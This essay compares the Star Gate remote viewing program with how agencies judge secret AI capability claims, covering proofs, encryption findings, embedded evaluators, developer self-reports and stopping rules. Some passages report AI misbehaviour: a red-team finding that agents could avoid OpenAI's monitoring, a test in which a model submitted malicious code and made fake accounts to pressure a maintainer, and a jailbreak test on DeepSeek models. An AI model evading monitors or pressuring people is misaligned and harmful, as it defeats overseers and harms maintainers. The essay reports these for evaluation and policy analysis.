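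The program could miss a goal without consequences, as it did with training. DIA began work on a comprehensive training program in fiscal 1981 and emphasised training again in 1984 and 1985. By 1995 SAIC had conceded that its methods had only limited success. It estimated that about one person in a hundred had a strong ability to begin with, which shifted the task from training viewers to finding them.

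### The best argument for continuing

Supporters could argue that the program was worth funding even if remote viewing was almost certainly nonsense. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it could become a dependable source of intelligence, and that such a source would be worth $50 billion. On paper, that chance is worth $50 million, well above the roughly $20 million the program cost. The program would break even at a chance of one in 2,500.

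The figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance of one in a thousand. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the bet is worth only $500,000, and nobody can tell by intuition which number is closer to the truth. Still, the argument reasonably supports the CIA's first $50,000 contract, because a cheap test is the natural way to find out.

Anyone who uses it must also lower the chance that the capability is real when tests fail. Suppose a real capability would pass a certain test 80 percent of the time, while a useless method would pass by luck 5 percent of the time. Their failure rates are then 20 and 95 percent, so each failure multiplies the odds that the capability is real by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21.

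| Failed tests | Chance that the capability exists | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million |
| 1 | about 1 in 4,700 | $10.5 million |
| 2 | about 1 in 22,500 | $2.2 million |
| 3 | about 1 in 107,000 | $0.5 million |

The money already spent can't be recovered, so the fair comparison is with the cost of one more year. Yearly costs on DIA's list averaged a little over $1 million. After three failures, another year is no longer worth funding. Even this calculation favors the program, because it assumes that one more year's funding would be enough to secure the whole $50 billion.

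The bet loses value much more slowly when the tests are weak. If a real capability would pass a test only three times in ten, the bet is still worth $20 million after three failures, and it takes thirteen to bring it below $1 million. The viewers' complaints to AIR about repetitive tasks and unsuitable questions may have been fair, but a failure excused on such grounds no longer counts against the capability, so if every failure is excused, the bet's value stays at $50 million.

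The same calculation should also include the program's successes, as a supporter could point out. One pass on the stricter test would raise the chance from one in a thousand to about one in 63. But a pass raises it that much only if a useless method would nearly always fail, and the dates left in SRI's transcripts gave a useless method a good chance of passing. The calculation also depends on the size of the payoff, and the modest effect in the later laboratory results falls far short of a source worth $50 billion.

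A program funded on this argument needs a stopping rule, written before the first test, covering what the viewers have to do, what counts as a pass, and how many failures end the funding. Kress wrote part of one in 1974, when he chose the crane and the derricks as his standard, but he then dropped the derricks. Congress came close in fiscal 1994, when it asked for a plan to find out whether Star Gate could meet "reasonable performance criteria", but that plan was to run for several more years.

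### The comparison with MKULTRA

Secrecy hid the program's failures and kept critics away, but Drummond's comparison of Star Gate with MKULTRA suggests that it may not be the main reason the program lasted. MKULTRA was the CIA's secret search for methods of mind control, which she dates from 1952. Neither program produced what its sponsors wanted. But MKULTRA's researchers often ignored scientific method and experimented on people without their knowledge, in one case luring them to a safe house and giving them LSD. Star Gate's researchers stated hypotheses, calculated probabilities and sent papers to journals.

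Drummond argues that officials in the 1950s took brainwashing for granted because it seemed to explain how anyone could become a communist, so they saw no need to ask MKULTRA's researchers for proof that it existed. Researchers studying psychic abilities faced disbelief from the start and tried to overcome it with stricter methods. They also had more supervision than MKULTRA's researchers. In November 1979 a review board under the Army's Surgeon General ruled that their work counted as research on human beings, and the Army's intelligence command then required them to submit it to the command's own board.

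The two programs belong to different periods, which weakens the comparison. A Senate inquiry exposed MKULTRA's abuses in 1975, and rules for research on people had become much stricter by then, so Star Gate might have been more careful than MKULTRA even if everybody had believed in it. Given the state of the early transcripts, though, "stricter" is only relative.

A better test of Drummond's argument comes from inside Star Gate, where the period and the secrecy were the same. From 1978 to 1983 the program sent staff to the Monroe Institute in Virginia, which sold courses in out-of-body experience using sounds played separately to each ear. The institute published little research and did not intend to prove anything to scientists. According to Drummond it didn't have to, because SRI's results had already convinced the officials who bought the courses. They spent $24,400 there in 1983. The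 following year Lieutenant General Brown, the director of the Army Staff, heard about the courses, objected to the lack of scientific standards and ordered the Army to end its involvement. Program officials then persuaded him to allow some advanced training. As Drummond's argument predicts, buyers who already believed asked for little evidence.

This makes it hard to argue that secrecy alone was the cause. Secrecy let sponsors avoid outside criticism, but their demands on researchers depended on what they already believed. Disbelief may even have helped Star Gate last, because sceptics kept asking whether the effect was real, and SRI and SAIC could answer with published statistics. Fewer people asked how often a viewing had helped a customer.

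Some of the program's supporters also wanted less secrecy. In March 1994 DIA and SAIC began reviewing old SRI reports for release and cleared 45 of them. The senators protecting Star Gate's budget hoped to turn parts of the program into "an open-world activity".

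## How claims about AI capabilities are checked when the evidence is secret

By late 2026, security agencies again had to judge claims whose evidence outsiders could not see, this time about AI. The evidence might come from a model that its developer had not released, or from methods that a government wanted to keep secret. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan described the problem as "massive uncertainty". He said decision-makers were torn between hearing that AI will end the human race and hearing that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". The paper concludes that governments need better information from the AI laboratories. OpenAI, which published the paper, is one of those laboratories and sells the models that governments have to judge.

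The checks differ mainly in who can repeat them. Anyone can rerun a computer-checked proof, but only people with clearances can examine a secret attack on encryption, and few people outside a company can test its claims about its own productivity.

### A proof that anyone can rerun

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

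OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. The program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust OpenAI or understand how its model works. It checks that the theorem follows from the definitions, but it doesn't check whether the definitions mean what readers think they mean. For example, someone could claim to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is an open conjecture, after accidentally defining "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept the proof because the theorem is trivially true under that definition.

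A milder problem arose with the Yang–Mills proof. A committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Even here, the computer did only part of the checking, and people who knew the physics had to do the rest.

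Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's proof for the first two weeks because the committee kept it private while comparing its definitions with the standard ones. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians objected. The Lean version was due on a public site on 10 November with a piece still missing, Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The 1,147-page written version was to follow later.

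On 25 November the committee released everything else it had. It still thought a short delay was useful, because the check had revealed the weak theorem and a failure to credit earlier work properly. But Douglas and colleagues accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and they wanted physicists to discuss the rules openly.

The committee accepted only the first submission. It marked the new material as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. OpenAI's claims, however, went further than the accepted theorem. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the physics institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, also mentions quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

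When Lean accepts a proof, an outsider can conclude that the theorem is true. The proof is less complete as evidence of what the model can do. It shows that the system produced such a result once, but not how many other problems it tried, what the attempt cost or how much people helped. A security agency also needs that information to judge how reliably a model does something.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

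In early December 2026 the US and British governments backed a claim whose evidence they would not show. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. The agency attributed the news to "Frontier SI companies", which had reported discoveries that affected some encryption already in use. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice at length.

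Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

By then several organisations had vouched for the discovery, but most of them had heard about it from somebody else.

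| Who | Date | Public position | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 2 December | Discoveries affect some systems in use | The companies |
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | By 3 December | Urgent; assume RSA and elliptic curves | A briefing |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | 3 December | New and valid | Its US partner |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Found separately | Their own research |

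The British confirmation is the most explicit. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it. Martin does not report him saying whether British mathematicians had worked through the argument themselves. If the NCSC relied on the NSA's judgement instead, there was one government check rather than two.

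Even one competent check of this kind is valuable, because a cryptographer with the full argument can follow it line by line. That is a much stronger basis for judgment than a customer had for marking a viewer's report "possibly true". The companies also brought the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests they believe the finding, although they could be sincere and still wrong.

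The agencies had another reason to welcome the news, because both already wanted organisations to replace old encryption faster. An NSA deadline for the change was due on 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that Britain's deadlines were optional, and the NCSC used the American advisory in its notice to stress the same timetable. This motive is a reason to be careful about how urgent the agencies made the threat sound, but a poor reason to doubt that the weakness exists, because officials who invented one would risk exposure as soon as the details came out.

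#### How serious the weaknesses are

An outsider could learn much less about how serious the weaknesses were. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat", while Whitehouse insisted that there was "no immediate threat" and left the British deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030. Both statements can be true. Spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an attack that nobody can carry out today still matters for information that must stay secret for twenty years.

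The reports about which methods were affected are harder to reconcile. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption, was affected. But according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard in online finance. The attack may weaken RSA without breaking it at that key length, or Prince may have been cautious, but the public statements don't settle the question.

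They also don't show how much of the work the models did. According to the joint statement, researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". That could mean that a model produced the whole attack from one request, or that a team of specialists used a model as an assistant for months. The difference matters a great deal to an agency that wants to know what a rival could do with a similar model.

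#### What the companies could have shown

Just over four months earlier, in late July, Anthropic had published two attacks in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and one on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, which presumably made publication easier. If companies publish only attacks like these in full, outsiders will have the most trouble checking the findings that matter most to security agencies.

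The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) why the two July attacks needed different checks. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES attack is a subtle speed-up. A Lean proof can help check such a result, but experts still have to make sure the theorem states the right claim, as they did with Yang–Mills.

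A company with a full attack, like the one on HAWK, can convince outsiders that it works without revealing the method. An outside group generates new keys, gives the company only the public halves, and checks whether it can return the private ones. But this test reveals which algorithm is weak, and the companies and the government wanted to hide that. The test also can't confirm an attack that improves on earlier ones but is still too slow to run. Suppose an attack cuts the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100. Mathematicians would be astonished, because that is about 268 million times less work. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, so nobody could demonstrate the attack on a real key.

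The companies could have used a simpler method to establish when they had their results. A program can turn a document into a short code, called a fingerprint, from which nobody can reconstruct the text. If a company publishes the fingerprint now and the document in two years, anyone can confirm that the document hasn't changed. The joint statement contains no fingerprint. Two separate discoveries are the best evidence in the episode, and dated fingerprints would eventually have let outsiders check at least that each company had its result before the public announcement.

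### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups.

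| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Each group publishes independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish, so the terms in the table are its most generous.

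METR had already shown what such access can reveal. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also learned that when the test began, nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

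An outsider can put a lot of weight on this report because it embarrassed the company that had granted the access, and the company then changed its practice. A favourable report would be harder to interpret. The evaluators might have found no problems because there were none, because the problems lay outside the agreed scope, or because the company had redacted the evidence.

Even a narrow redaction can matter. If a report states how many times an agent escaped the monitor in 50 attempts, blacking out that number prevents readers from knowing whether escapes were rare or routine. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing how many redactions a company required, the reasons for them, and whether the evaluators objected to any. An evaluator can refuse OpenAI's request for a delay, but one who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

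METR also works at both companies, so it can compare them. But two METR reports that agree are weaker evidence than two independent checks that agree, because both reports may share the same methods and blind spots.

Competitors have more reason to find fault. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. But they tested only models that were already public, so the exercise could not have checked a claim about a secret one.

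### The developer's own word

The public has only the developer's word for some claims about AI. One of the most important concerns how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, since a company whose models help improve their successors might quickly get far ahead of its rivals.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly and that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, the senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive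 self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

The two statements could both be true, even though they sound contradictory. Suppose the index rises by 20 points in each of two years. In the first year, researchers and extra computing power supply all 20 points. In the second, they supply only 14 because the easy ideas have run out, and help from AI supplies the other 6. The index shows no acceleration, yet Kavukcuoglu can truthfully call AI a major factor, because progress would have slowed by 30% without it. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between the collection of the October report's data and the interview, or one of the statements may have been loosely worded.

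The 88 percent doesn't show how much AI speeds up the lab's work either. A person who spends one minute approving a plan and a person who writes half the code may both count as steering or contributing, though AI saved the first far more time. DeepMind could give a much better answer by publishing the index with an explanation of how it is built, and by randomly assigning similar tasks to teams with and without AI help. Until somebody does that, outsiders can conclude that the lab uses AI heavily, but not how much faster it works as a result.

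A developer's motives are hard to correct for because it wants investors to believe that its model is powerful and governments to believe that the model is under control. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to satisfy both audiences before selling shares to the public. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Holding back part of a product reduces sales, which makes the warning more believable than a plain boast, but the warning also signals to investors how strong the product is.

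### Estimating how far behind a rival is

The leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. Anyone with enough computers can download the weights and run and test the model, so American evaluators can check these models even though a Chinese laboratory has no reason to let them in.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a comparison of this kind for hacking skills, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, found a smaller gap using general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, about six months behind.

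The estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Chinese models may be weaker at hacking than at other tasks, or the gap may have narrowed between October and December. Lags in months can also be less stable than they look, because a difference of one point on a test can move the estimate by half a year unless the estimator smooths out the jumps between releases. Suppose the best closed model improves once in April and once in October, and an open model comes out on 1 December. If the open model scores just above the October model, it is at most two months behind. If it scores just below, it has matched only the April model, and the lag is about eight months.

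A bigger problem for security agencies is that the comparison leaves out secret models on both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, so the American frontier was further ahead than public scores showed. Chinese laboratories may also have stronger models than the ones they publish. The estimates measure the gap between public models, and nobody can calculate the gap between the secret ones without knowing how capable they are.

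The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models in September 2025, using 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

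Those models are long out of date, but the test is still a useful example because other people could download the same weights and repeat much of it. They had some reason to repeat it because the Commerce Department presented the results as proof of American dominance, and a government that competes with China benefits from such a result just as a developer benefits from a good score.

### Government buyers and outside auditors

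Agencies that want to use a model, rather than assess a rival's, need to test it on their own work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described one such test in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from military medicine tried three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

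Testing models with real users on real tasks is a good idea, because a high score on a public benchmark may not predict how well a model works in a military hospital. But the count of 800 mistakes is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the testers read, or how often tired doctors make the same mistakes. The trial was meant to help the Pentagon write later tests and didn't set a level a model had to reach.

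Intelligence agencies do more of their testing in secret. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden ordered the NSA to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities and the Energy Department to do similar work on nuclear risks. An accompanying framework required agencies to test AI under realistic conditions before putting it to high-impact uses. These 2024 orders contain no test results, and they do not show how an agency decides in 2026 that a particular model is reliable enough to buy.

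The result of a buyer's test also depends on how much computing power and how many attempts the tester allows. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts will probably fail a test that allows one try, but it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. One success is enough for a hacker who can see when an attack has worked. The same model is nearly useless to an analyst who needs a correct answer the first time and can't tell which answers are wrong. A "pass" or "fail" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts and the computing power used.

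Governments publish some AI tests even when the results are awkward. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The result is good evidence of what the model would do in that setting but weaker evidence about the version customers use.

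The White House wants outside auditors to do part of this checking. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time may have to work for a month without them. The standards cover controls such as who may use a model and who monitors it, so a company could meet them all and still be wrong about what its model can do.

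## What the remote viewing case implies for judging AI claims

Star Gate's sponsors and customers made mistakes they could just as easily have made with a tool that worked. The man who ran the experiments also judged them, nobody wrote down what would count as failure, and customers took free reports without asking how often earlier ones had been right. A security agency can make the same mistakes with an AI system, even though AI plainly works at many tasks and nobody has convincingly shown that remote viewing works at all.

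Applying lessons from Star Gate to AI is an inference from the histories of the two. Studies of missiles, lasers and AI independently support some of the rules below.

### Why armed forces expect too much of new technology

Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) gives the fullest account of why armed forces overrate new technology. Lin, a Stanford researcher who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, finds psychological, cultural and organisational causes.

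The psychological cause is that people accept welcome evidence, such as a promising test, if they can believe it, but accept unwelcome evidence only if they must. The cultural cause is the American military's "can-do" attitude, which makes doubt look like disloyalty. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that missile defence was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems". The organisational cause is competition for money, which gives a manager whose program could lose its budget good reason to leave out bad news. In *New Tech, Old Traps*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Lin said that "nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems". Outsiders can't tell whether a manager who leaves out bad news believes the optimistic account, and Lin thinks the effect may be the same either way.

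One of his examples is the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years, roughly 25 times the usual estimate of Star Gate's cost, before cancelling it in 2021. The gun fired at very high speed, but its barrels wore out quickly and ships couldn't supply enough power to fire it often.

Lin's account fits only part of Star Gate's history. The contractor and the Fort Meade unit depended on the next budget, but by the 1990s the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaders were reluctant to host the program, and the optimism came from Congress. A rule that restrains only program managers would not have applied to the people in Congress who kept the program going.

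Lin doesn't recommend disbelief either, and thinks people usually expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. In 1977, for example, Congress's auditors criticised the plan for GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. In the Gulf War of 1991 a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms, but nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now relies on the system.

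He therefore wants to judge military AI case by case. The US Air Force uses one system to predict failures in thousands of components across more than 3,000 aircraft, and he counts it as a success. An experimental program for recognising missiles, which made the news in 2021, was a failure. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 percent of the time, and it gave 90 percent confidence for its wrong answers.

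### Judges who don't depend on the claimant

Edwin May ranked all the responses in SAIC's remote viewing experiments himself, so nobody could separate the viewers' ability from his own. An AI developer is in a similar position when it writes the test, runs the model and grades the answers. Even an honest developer can get a flattering score this way, because a grader who knows which summary came from the company's model may read a vague sentence more generously.

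The remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the questions, keep them from the developer, and grade the answers without knowing who or what produced them. Lin recommends a similar approach for military technology in general, with independent technical reviews and hostile testing from the start of a program.

The best objection to outside testing is that an outsider may not know how to get good work out of the system. May said much the same about his viewers. The argument is stronger for AI, because a model's score can change a great deal with the instructions, tools and computing power it is given, so an inexperienced tester could conclude that a capable model is useless.

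Dividing the work can meet both concerns. The developer sets up the system and writes its instructions, then hands everything over before seeing any questions. May could have done the same by writing down his viewers' habits for a new judge. Some AI results hardly need a judge, since a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. The rule matters most for work such as intelligence summaries, where the score depends on somebody's opinion.

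### A real ability can still fail its users

The CIA asked AIR to assess separately whether remote viewing was real and whether it was useful. Within the program, research and operations were largely separate. The last manager told Mumford and colleagues that he knew the laboratory findings but had not used them in running the viewers. The viewers wanted research on their actual work rather than further narrow demonstrations that the effect existed.

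With AI the danger is almost the reverse, because a demonstration can show within minutes that a model can do something, and the buyer may then stop asking questions. Lin gives a reason to keep asking by comparing AI to the shipping container, a plain steel box that transformed trade because ships, cranes and trucks all adapted to its standard size. The value of such a technology depends on what surrounds it, so testing the model alone can't measure that value.

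Opponents also adapt. Lin describes a military system that had learned to detect people by how they walk and move. A squad of US marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree in front of them and turning somersaults. The system may have been very good at detecting people who walked normally, but an intruder has no reason to walk normally.

#### A search for hidden sites

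In the summer and autumn of 1993, Star Gate's viewers received eight tasks on North Korean tunnels. They typically got a map of a large part of the country and had to identify the tunnels in it. The customer's written evaluation was largely complimentary, according to the analyst who compiled the program's scores, but it contained nothing specific about how useful the answers had been. For a search like this, the customer needs to know what share of the marked places contain a tunnel.

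The share of a system's positive findings that are correct can be low even when the system is accurate. Suppose an AI system finds 90 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of empty places. A laboratory tests it on 100 places with a site and 100 without. An agency then uses it to search 10,000 places, of which 100 have a site.

| | Laboratory test | Real search |
|---|---|---|
| Places with a site | 100 | 100 |
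| Empty places | 100 | 9,900 |
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 15% |

The system performs equally well in both columns. It has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at every empty place, and the real search has 99 times as many empty places. In general:

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

For the real search, that is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15 percent.

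If each alarm takes an analyst a day to check, the agency spends 585 working days to find 90 sites, including 495 days checking empty places. Mumford and colleagues had the same worry about the viewers' reports, which left customers to sort out what was relevant and could lead them down "blind alleys".

A defender of the system could fairly reply that 15 percent is a very good result. An analyst who checked places at random would need about 100 days per site, compared with 6.5 days using the system. If a check only means looking at another photograph for ten minutes, the whole list takes less than 100 hours. But if a check means sending an agent across a border, 495 wasted trips could be disastrous. Whether the system is useful depends on what each check requires and how much harm a mistake would do, and the laboratory score doesn't measure either.

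For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. The agency could also run every alarm through a second system with the same error rates. If the two systems made their mistakes independently, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. But systems trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes on the same barns and quarries, and then the second check would remove few false alarms.

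The agency also doesn't know how many sites exist. If there were only 10 among the 10,000 places, the same system would give 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be right. A sensible trial would therefore use a region that has a realistic proportion of empty ground and where the agency already knows every site.

### Predictions written down first

Kress chose two features of a Soviet site as his test of Pat Price, then dropped one because Price's description of the other had impressed him so much. People who judge AI can shift the standard in the same way. A company may try a model on a hundred problems and announce only the five it solved, or an official may see one brilliant answer and forget what the agency wanted the model for.

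To prevent this, before the test begins, the tester should record the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as failure. Lin adds that supporters of a program should state the period over which others should judge its promise. He suggests a period from first funding to full operation, because many problems appear only during testing and early use.

A log is especially useful if it records how confident the system was. Suppose a model gives 20 answers with 90 percent confidence in each. If that confidence is justified, about 18 should be right, and only about one in 2,400 such logs would have 12 or fewer right, so even a short log can reveal severe overconfidence. The answers Star Gate's viewers gave about the Middle East in 1990 and 1991 could have been a simpler log, without confidence levels, but nobody scored them numerically.

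Logging leaves no place for surprises. Models sometimes turn out to be good at things nobody planned to test, and an evaluator who ignored every unplanned result would miss them. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that early reports of a breakthrough are hard to tell from errors. The 1982 report of prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA, contradicted what most biologists believed but proved correct. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen without extreme heat, also contradicted accepted science, but it did not hold up.

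The log can include surprises, as long as each one is treated as a reason for another test, with the prediction written down beforehand. May's team did this with its narrower set of video clips, although the single judge remained a problem.

### Customers who give something up

Star Gate's reports were free, and most of the customers AIR interviewed would not have spent their own money on them. An AI tool can also look popular because its users don't pay for it. If headquarters buys the licences and urges everyone to use them, heavy use may show only that people followed instructions.

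An agency could require a unit to give up something, such as part of its budget or another service, in exchange for an AI tool. Star Gate's last manager proposed something similar when he told AIR that the government should buy viewings on contract as it needed them. An agency would then have had to decide each time whether a viewing was worth the price.

This rule is weaker than the others because a customer who pays may be wrong. Star Gate's officials paid for the Monroe Institute's courses because they already believed in them. The price a customer pays shows how convinced they are, which is useful to know when everyone is politely praising a free service, but it is not evidence that the service is accurate.

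Charging for a tool could also discourage the small trials that armed forces need. Lin wants more soldiers to try new tools in their own units. He estimates that such local work gets less than 1 percent of the $384.3 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in weapons and research in fiscal 2026. A fair compromise would be to make the trial free and charge only for continued use. During the trial, the unit should record the hours it spends checking the tool's output, since checking takes staff time no matter who pays for the licence.

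### When to stop, and when to try again

Star Gate never had a set score at which it would end, and by 1995 Utts and Hyman disagreed even about whether more proof would help. Mumford and colleagues wrote that any new investment should depend on showing both that the phenomenon existed and that it could consistently produce specific, accurate information. That was a good rule, but they proposed it 23 years after the program's first payment.

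AI projects can drift in the same way, because a more capable model is always on the way and supporters can blame every failure on the current one. Lin recommends setting decision points at which a military program either continues or ends, and releasing money only as the program makes progress. A rule like this also makes it harder to justify one more year by citing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

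The history of AI provides the best objection to stopping rules. In 1983 the Pentagon's research arm began a ten-year, $1 billion program in machine intelligence, which computer scientists criticised from the start as unrealistic. According to *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), the program failed in the Pentagon's eyes, and during the long "AI winter" that followed, funders avoided large investments and abandoned promising research. Funders were wrong to give up on so much of the field, even though the critics were right about the program.

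Ciocca and colleagues feared that inflated expectations and impatience with failure would cause another such retreat. AI has advanced enormously since they wrote in 2021, so the setback they feared has not happened. Their argument still shows that a stopping rule should end a particular project that has failed at a particular job, and set the conditions for another attempt. An agency that keeps its test can run it on a new model in a few hours, whereas SRI and SAIC needed months of sessions to learn anything.

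A stopping rule may also be ignored. Lin told the Texas National Security Review that in budget fights "rational analysis actually doesn't affect things, except on the margin". Congress, for example, kept Star Gate going after the program's own managers had lost interest. A rule is harder to ignore if funding ends automatically when the system fails, because somebody must then openly ask for more.

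### Claims about what a rival can do

American analysts judged Soviet psychics by American experiments, so they treated weak evidence from those experiments as a reason to fear the Soviet Union and to pay for more experiments.

AI is open to the same mistake, and other authors have made this connection. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily. Its rivals might then spend heavily trying to copy something that nobody can do. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues more broadly that talk of an AI arms race misjudges the risks and adds new ones.

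The Bulletin's main historical example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but others disregarded their views, and the true figures stayed secret for years.

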